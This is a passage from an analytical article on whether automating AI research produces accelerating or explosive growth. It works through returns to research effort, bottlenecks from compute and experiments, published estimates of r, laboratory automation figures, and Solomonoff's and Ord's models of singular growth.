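The left-hand side is the flow of new ideas, measured by how much they add each year to A, the efficiency of the technology. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. In AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computation.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces only 52 per cent more ideas, because some of them repeat each other's work.

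The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, a fixed workforce can keep efficiency growing at the same rate for ever. If β is 0.5, the growth rate it achieves falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

There is good evidence that β is above 0. Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Everywhere they looked, ideas were getting harder to find. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cited against Bostrom comes from this example.

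But chip density rose far more than research effort did. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. So ideas can get much harder to find while the returns to research remain high.

This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. In the equation, growth stays steady if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. When labour doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so efficiency must rise by a factor of 2^(λ÷β), which is λ ÷ β doublings. Hence

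r = λ ÷ β

For chips, r was about 5. But chip research did not take off by itself, because people did the research, and their number did not rise automatically with chip density.

### When AI supplies the labour

Ord sets out what changes if AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the amount of computing hardware, H, multiplied by efficiency:

L = H × A

If a new method halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, made a similar move in 1985 when he modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law. Substituting H × A for L in Jones's equation gives

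dA/dt = δ × H^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With hardware fixed, this is the simple law of self-improvement, k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p > 1, that is, if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because more researchers are at work, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining problems are harder. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three illustrative cases with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months.

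| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | the same | 1.2 times |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 7.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 12.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 30.4 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 12.8 years |

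In the last column, AI does all the research and progress still slows, so full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. In the first column, progress accelerates only gently, and ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) arrive 15 months earlier than they would at a steady pace.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it starts. If automation suddenly gave a laboratory a hundred times as much research labour, a λ of 0.6 would make progress about 16 times faster, and the first doubling would take less than two weeks instead of six months. With β at 0.86, r would be below 1, but ten doublings would still take about ten months, which would be an intelligence explosion in the broad sense. This assumes that λ stays at 0.6 through a hundredfold jump in labour, and Trammell's article for Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that it would with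 very large workforces.

The formula L = H × A also assumes that discoveries that reduce the computation needed to train a model also reduce the computation needed to run it. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed for training, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computation needed to run each one. A discovery that halves only the training computation does not let the same chips run more researchers. Developers could still use the saved computation to train a more capable model, so a fuller account has to include capability.

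### Adding up the feedback paths

An improvement in efficiency can affect later research in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues draw these as a network of arrows, each with an elasticity. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three steps:

1. Multiply the elasticities along each path that leads from efficiency back to the flow of new ideas.
2. Add up the results for all the paths.
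3. Compare the sum with 1. Growth accelerates only if the sum is larger.

When AI supplies the labour, greater efficiency raises the output of ideas in Jones's equation in two ways. The direct effect has an elasticity of 1 − β. The effect through labour has an elasticity of λ, because 1 per cent more efficiency gives 1 per cent more labour, which gives λ per cent more ideas. With λ at 0.6, the two elasticities sum to 1.1 if β is 0.5 and 0.74 if β is 0.86. This sum is the same as the earlier exponent, so the two methods agree.

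The general condition also works for longer paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct path contributes 0.5. Along the second path, 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI systems 0.8 per cent more capable, 1 per cent more capability adds 0.9 per cent to research effort, and 1 per cent more effort yields 0.6 per cent more ideas. Multiplying these gives the second path's contribution, 0.43, and the two paths sum to 0.93, so growth slows. If later systems are more useful to researchers and the 0.9 becomes 1.1, the sum rises to 1.03 and growth accelerates. In a note on the paper for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, co-authors Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

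Using elasticities also avoids part of the problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. If researchers replaced their measure of capability with its square, the elasticity of capability with respect to its inputs would double, and the elasticity of what it affects with respect to capability would halve. Their product would stay the same, and so would the conclusion about algorithmic efficiency, but whether capability itself accelerates would still depend on the scale.

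A little algebra gives a shorter version of the condition:

r × s > 1

Here s is the percentage by which research effort rises, through better AI, when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If AI does all the research and labour rises in proportion to efficiency, s is 1 and r must again exceed 1. If s is 0.5, r must exceed 2.

Separating r from s is useful because we can estimate r from historical growth rates. If efficiency steadily doubles every year while research effort steadily doubles every two years, r is 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that r is probably above 1 for AI software, while Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts today's whole loop below the threshold. These findings are compatible because a high r cannot sustain an acceleration while s is small.

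### Loops through hardware and revenue

So far the amount of hardware has stayed fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets it grow in a model with two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field makes research in another more productive. For instance, better AI software could help engineers design better chips, which could run more AI researchers. Economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for further research. Growth accelerates if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither does alone.

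An example with invented numbers shows how revenue can make the difference. Take the slowing case with an r of 0.7, in which AI does all the research. Let capability rise by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in either algorithmic efficiency or the hardware used for training. Let a 1 per cent gain in capability bring the developer 0.2 per cent more revenue, and let its hardware grow in line with revenue. Three paths now lead from capability back to capability:

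| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Better AI does more research, which raises efficiency | 0.70 |
| Revenue buys more hardware for training | 0.20 |
| Revenue buys more hardware for research, which raises efficiency | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Total | 1.04 |

The software loop would fade by itself, but the total is 1.04, just above the threshold of 1 for gains to compound. This calculation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so it leaves out the direct path from efficiency to new ideas. The 1.04 is therefore not the exponent in Jones's equation, although the threshold is 1 in both.

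Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can run through a single company's revenue as well as through the whole economy. An AI company that earns more can buy more chips long before AI has a noticeable effect on national income. However, the link between capability and spending is loose, because investors fund much of the laboratories' spending based on their expectations. A promising model could therefore attract money for new hardware before it earns anything, and spending could fall if investors lost confidence, even while models improved.

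Economic loops can also become much stronger if machines take over physical production. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that automating production would greatly raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone might not. If machines can build more machines without human labour, their number can grow exponentially even without new ideas. If each machine also gets better at building others, growth is faster than exponential.

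Natural resources could still limit this growth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which a fixed resource such as land receives a constant share of income, and machines receive nearly all the rest. If machines accumulate in line with output, the long-run growth rate is

output growth = technology growth ÷ the fixed resource's share

If the fixed resource receives 5 per cent of income, technology that improves by 1 per cent a year would let output grow by 20 per cent a year. In an economy without automation, where machines receive only a third of income and the amount of labour is fixed, the same technology would give growth of about 1.5 per cent. The resource therefore prevents further acceleration, but growth is still more than ten times as fast as it would be without automation. If machines could not reduce the amount of a resource needed for each unit of output, that resource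 would limit growth much more tightly and eventually stop it.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields was enough to produce singular growth within six years. The result depends on the strengths they gave to the loops, but it shows that modest automation outside software can matter a good deal. The economic loops will probably be slower than the software loop because companies must first earn the money and build the hardware.

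### How bottlenecks weaken the loop

A bottleneck lowers s, the response of research effort to greater efficiency. Amdahl's law shows how far s can fall if nothing can replace the scarce input. Consider research that is 80 per cent thinking and 20 per cent waiting for experiments, and let thinking speed rise in proportion to algorithmic efficiency:

| Speed of thought | Share of the remaining time spent thinking (s) | r needed for acceleration |
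|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4% | 26 |

A loop with an r of 2 would accelerate at first, then slow down well before thought became ten times faster. The accelerating case in the earlier table, with an r of 1.2, would be below the threshold from the start.

If thought can partly replace experiments, the outcome is less severe. In one common model, doubling either thought or experiments multiplies research effort by about 1.4, however much of the other is available. Then s stays at 0.5, so an r above 2 is always enough for gains to compound. The disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore largely about how well abundant inputs can replace scarce ones.

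Computing power for experiments could well be a scarce input. A million AI researchers would think of far more experiments than the available chips could run. Choosing experiments better would help, but Cunningham and colleagues think the existing estimates of how well labour can replace experimental computing power are inconclusive.

Training hardware may limit progress in another way. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some methods help only at scale. In an extreme hypothetical case, capability equals training computation, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 200 adds nothing until T also rises.

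On a more hopeful reading of the same evidence, developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Past progress doesn't show how many such methods there are.

Data could also run short if AI systems need better examples or training tasks than developers can supply. But some algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, and AI systems could help design new training tasks.

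Human judgement is a bottleneck if AI can write code and run experiments but can't reliably choose worthwhile questions. More AI labour then leaves human researchers with more results to evaluate. This bottleneck would weaken as AI took over more of the choices. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks faster than the work still done by humans comes to dominate the total.

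In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham consider none of the evidence for these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are commenting on their own paper, so this is not an independent assessment, but their view seems fair, since several of the most important elasticities in this debate have no good estimates.

### Narrow and broad capability

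The software loop requires only that AI be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capability that helps with algorithmic research from the broad capability that raises economic output. Narrow capability could accelerate without broad capability. Programming and mathematics are likely candidates for rapid progress, because a system can often check its own answers. Running a hospital is harder to practise, since feedback is slow and mistakes can harm patients.

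How much this matters depends on how well gains in efficiency carry over into broad capability. In the earlier case, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If the percentage growth in broad capability from each doubling is also 10 per cent smaller than from the one before, the annual growth rate of broad capability falls by about 3 per cent per doubling (0.9 ÷ 0.93 is about 0.97). Algorithmic research would be accelerating while progress in broad capability slowed.

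A purely narrow acceleration would also miss much of the economic loop, because the extra research skill would bring in little revenue outside AI development. But the acceleration may not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system searching for better algorithms could discover how to make AI learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after its release. Either discovery could help with many of the tasks where progress had been slow.

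### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up only part of its own development. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each need 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only the second.

| Efficiency of the second step | Total computation | Overall efficiency | Second step's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 62.5 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 8 | 56.25 | 1.78 | 11% |
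| No limit | approaches 50 | approaches 2 | approaches 0% |

The first doubling of the second step's efficiency raises overall efficiency by 33 per cent, but the third raises it by only 11 per cent. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency can at most double if the first step doesn't improve. The sum of the elasticities can be above 1 at first, but it falls as the unimproved step comes to use most of the resources. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

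A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving has little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, research on that program can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands or more and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. For example, a system can quickly test whether a change makes an existing model run faster. A new model design is harder to judge, because a convincing test may require an expensive training run. After the easily tested improvements run out, progress could speed up again if AI got better at predicting the results of those runs from small experiments.

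## What measurements of AI research show about the loop

Gains in AI research compound if r × s is greater than 1, where r is the returns to research effort and s is how strongly research effort responds to more efficient AI. Researchers estimate r from the history of software. Most of the evidence on s comes from AI companies' reports about their own work, and it covers less than two years.

### Estimates of r

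The simplest estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It works only while both grow steadily, and software progress is often uneven. The chess program Stockfish improved in small, uneven steps between 2013 and 2024, with one large jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) therefore developed statistical versions of Jones's equation that allow for random fluctuations and jumps.

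Estimates of r depend on what is counted as research effort, and better statistics can't settle that choice. For chess, the count could include only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts from a few people and grows faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Both counts leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

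Several later estimates concern AI itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range in their 2025 report for Forethought, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed it with a central figure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for three fields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli lists most of these figures beside his own:

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
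|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is the main exception, and it depends on a rough measure of effort. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out anyone who works on AI without publishing.

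Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is based mainly on the computation needed to run models, which determines the size of an AI workforce. Most earlier estimates use the computation needed to train them. His main source tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Apart from the effect of cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut that price about 3.2-fold a year. Because these data cover only a few models over a short period, he combined them with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered the estimated annual gain to about 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading laboratories, his measure of research effort, grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore grew only slightly faster than effort, and r came out at 1.07.

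In Tadepalli's model, AI must also take over research tasks quickly enough. He estimates this speed from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He therefore estimates returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but he assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of AI research.

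When Tadepalli varied all his inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, and the sources' estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of more than ten. Knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

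### From r to tenfold faster progress

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate what could happen once AI does all AI research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
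2. At that rate, progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings.
3. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months.

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that r stays constant, that AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because progress must reach physical limits, but they don't know how far away those limits are.

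The λ of 1.40 is also surprising. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output of ideas by 2.6, as if each newcomer made the others more productive. Economists usually assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work, which keeps λ at 1 or below. The table shows the calculation repeated with lower values of λ, and then with Tadepalli's r.

| λ | r | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Total gain in efficiency | Time |
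|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 8.5 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 1.39 | 12 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 20 | about a millionfold | 37 months |
| 1 | 1.07 | 51 | about 2 quadrillion-fold | 7.6 years |

In the last row, r is above 1, so progress accelerates, but software would have to become about two quadrillion times as efficient before progress was ten times faster. Efficiency would probably reach a limit long before that, so the size of r matters as much as whether it exceeds 1.

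The 17-month figure may be too long in one respect, because the calculation starts from today's pace and omits the immediate speedup that full automation would bring.

### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates of r come from years when computing power grew very quickly. If bigger computers produced some of the progress that the estimates credit to research, r would be lower in a loop that runs on fixed hardware.

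Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for the main training stage of language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this reduction, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions, so the improvements partly overlap.

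Gundlach and colleagues found the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the computation in use by 2023, its advantage was 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, added a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for most of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6 in 11 years.

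The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, but laboratories had kept training larger models. Algorithms would have seemed to improve every year when compared with the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over it grows with scale, but not when compared with the first transformer.

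Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency growth, about 9 per cent a year, counts only the progress that does not depend on scale. Dividing that by the growth in laboratory staff would give an r of only 0.1. This would be too pessimistic even for a laboratory that could buy no more chips, because a new design as good as the transformer would still bring a large gain on the computers it already owned. The finding does suggest that such gains come from rare discoveries, two in 11 years by this count, rather than from a steady supply of small improvements.

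The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out the later stages of training, where developers have made much of their recent progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all stages together.

### Whether computing power holds research back

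Laboratories also need computing power to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well researchers' thinking can replace it. They used the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Abundant AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips if this elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually limit research however much labour is available.

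The 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation, computation per employee rose by 2.58 per cent. An elasticity of substitution this high means that labour and computation replace each other easily.

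But if researchers can test an idea properly only on a model almost as large as the best ones, the relevant input is the number of such experiments. The best models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. When the input is measured this way, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking cannot replace a missing experiment at all. Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck, because they make the experiments and the best models more powerful in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion on fixed hardware is plausible in the first case, but that in the second it would require ideas to become easier to find, which they consider unlikely.

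Neither result is secure. The companies don't publish how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction would not matter if it never changed. But the assumption also fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which the second estimate depends on. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent.

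The favourable elasticity of 2.58 also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. The gap is small enough that it could be chance.

The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Language model research includes one case where they did and one where they didn't. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in very small models. But the rule that Chinchilla scaling replaced also came from experiments, and it was wrong partly because those experiments used models that were too small.

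Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### A calibration of the whole loop

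Cunningham and colleagues combine the available figures to check whether AI research has already passed the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks. For a sense of scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The loop will therefore slow down unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 4.5 points when training computation doubles, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. So research effort must double for every 4.5 points gained, which is about 15 per cent per point (ln 2 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.15).

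The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09), which would give the loop a little over half the strength needed to reach the threshold. To reach it over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive.

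These inputs are all rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, because it is the staff's own estimate. It also refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the 16 points. It measures how much faster people work, but research effort also depends on computing power for experiments. All this suggests the true figure is below 9 per cent. But a recent rise may not show in an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe each new point now adds more than earlier ones did.

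The threshold is just as uncertain, because r depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table keeps the other inputs the same and uses four of the published rates:

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training stage, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold (main training stage; the rate used) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
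| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest rate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent and the conclusion reverses. An increase in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this use now makes up a large part of research effort, effort has more than tripled in a year and r is lower. No laboratory publishes the spending figures needed to check this.

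Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it. They cite this same calibration, so they don't support it independently. The evidence also comes from fewer researchers than you might expect from the number of papers, because Parker Whitfill helped produce the calibration, the study of computing power and one of the main estimates of r.

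### What laboratories report and what tests find

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own automation. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. For the second figure, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. But Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

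These shares measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research has become. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The fourfold gain that staff reported dates from the spring, when AI's share was still close to 1 per cent, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with work they still led. That is possible, but the automation figures do not confirm it.

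Counts of code are an even weaker guide. Anthropic engineers each added about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, an increase twice as large as the productivity gain that staff reported. An AI system can easily write more code than a task needs, and much of a laboratory's code does not lead to better algorithms.

Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant to the loop, because judgement about what to try next could become a bottleneck. Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This suggests AI is improving at more than writing code, although Anthropic was again testing its own product.

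Studies from outside the laboratories have found smaller effects. In 2025 METR found that AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive, though they used models from early that year. In its 2026 survey, which also relied on self-reports, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the gain at Anthropic were also twofold, each point on the index would have added about 4 per cent to research effort, well below 15.

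Success on tests can also overstate how useful AI is at work. Another 2026 study by METR researchers found that many AI-written changes that passed a standard programming benchmark were not good enough to add to the actual software. On research tasks, the newest models often beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program faster, but they still do badly at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

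METR came closest to measuring the loop directly in July 2026, when it gave AI agents money to spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to interviews with contributors, people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but they had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so they don't show when agents would stop making progress in other research. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether better AI keeps finding improvements for longer.

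## Steady, explosive and irregular growth

When r × s is above 1, progress speeds up, but it can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement also keep getting shorter.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research behind faster computers, and that they double computing speed in two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

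2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But the tenth would take 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes, far less time than any factory needs to make a chip.

This is Ord's simplified version of Ray Solomonoff's model. The original, which Solomonoff published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), starts with slower progress and includes money. It has two equations:

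dc/dt = m × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending, m, buys more AI researchers as computing gets cheaper, and more researchers make the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set k so that the original community would double x every four years, and a community twice as large would double it every two.

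If a year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human research community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not expect infinite growth. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that his equations depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially. But he thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

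### What singular growth requires

Ord generalised the argument to any loop that improves in steps. Each round has a length and a gain, and growth is singular only if two conditions both hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite number.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths add up to infinity, ability stays finite at every date, as it does with yearly steps. If they add up to four years, infinitely many rounds finish within four years, and the gains carry ability past every level as long as they don't shrink too quickly. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, as these examples show:

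| Length of round n | Gain in round n | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | 1 | singular after 4 years |
| 1 ÷ n^1.01 years | 1 ÷ n | singular after about 101 years |
| 1 ÷ n years | ability A is multiplied by 2^A | extremely fast, but finite at every date |
| 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, … | ½, ¼, ⅛, … | levels off within 2 years |

The outcomes in the second and third rows, which are Ord's, seem swapped. Ability reaches infinity in the second row even though each gain is smaller than the last, but never does in the third, where it grows extremely fast. The second loop would also look harmless for decades, because its growth would be only slightly faster than linear. It gains about 10 units in its first ten years and about 69 in its first fifty.

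The roboticist Hans Moravec found that Solomonoff's argument does not require speed to double with each generation. If the first generation of machines takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast, all the generations together take 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, a million generations take 29 years, and the total grows without limit as more are added.

### A minimum generation time

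In practice, the length of a round probably can't shrink towards zero. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's chip-printing technology, to months for a better way of training a model, to seconds for a change in the software around a model. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones also make progress.

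Any minimum time per round, however short, rules out singular growth, but growth can still be fast. If each round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. If each of those 52 rounds doubled ability, ability would grow about 4.5 quadrillion-fold in that year.

A fixed delay has a similar effect in continuous models. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* analyses a loop in which each improvement starts to help with research only after a set time. With a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' estimate of r, about 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had reached ten times its original capability would reach 100 times after 6.4 months, 10,000 times after 12.8 months and 100 million times after 19.2 months.

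Many models leave out this delay. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use the power law of self-improvement to calculate the latest date by which ability would become infinite if the exponent were above 1. If ability starts at 1 and initially grows by one unit a year, an exponent of 1.1 puts that date ten years after the start. They suggest that laboratories estimate the exponent from records of power use, bandwidth and benchmark scores, and use power caps to prevent runaway growth. An estimate above 1 would be a reasonable warning of acceleration, but it would not show that growth was heading for infinity, because the calculation assumes that every gain feeds back at once.

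Growth figures alone can be misleading in the same way. Ord points out that if a system improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, its ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, which is finite at every date. Many people would nevertheless suspect a singularity after seeing the first three figures. Even a doubling time that falls towards zero does not prove that a singularity is coming, since it can fall because the gains are growing while the rounds stay the same length. He therefore suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the later stage that uses automatically checked tasks.

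### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, each round of research gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

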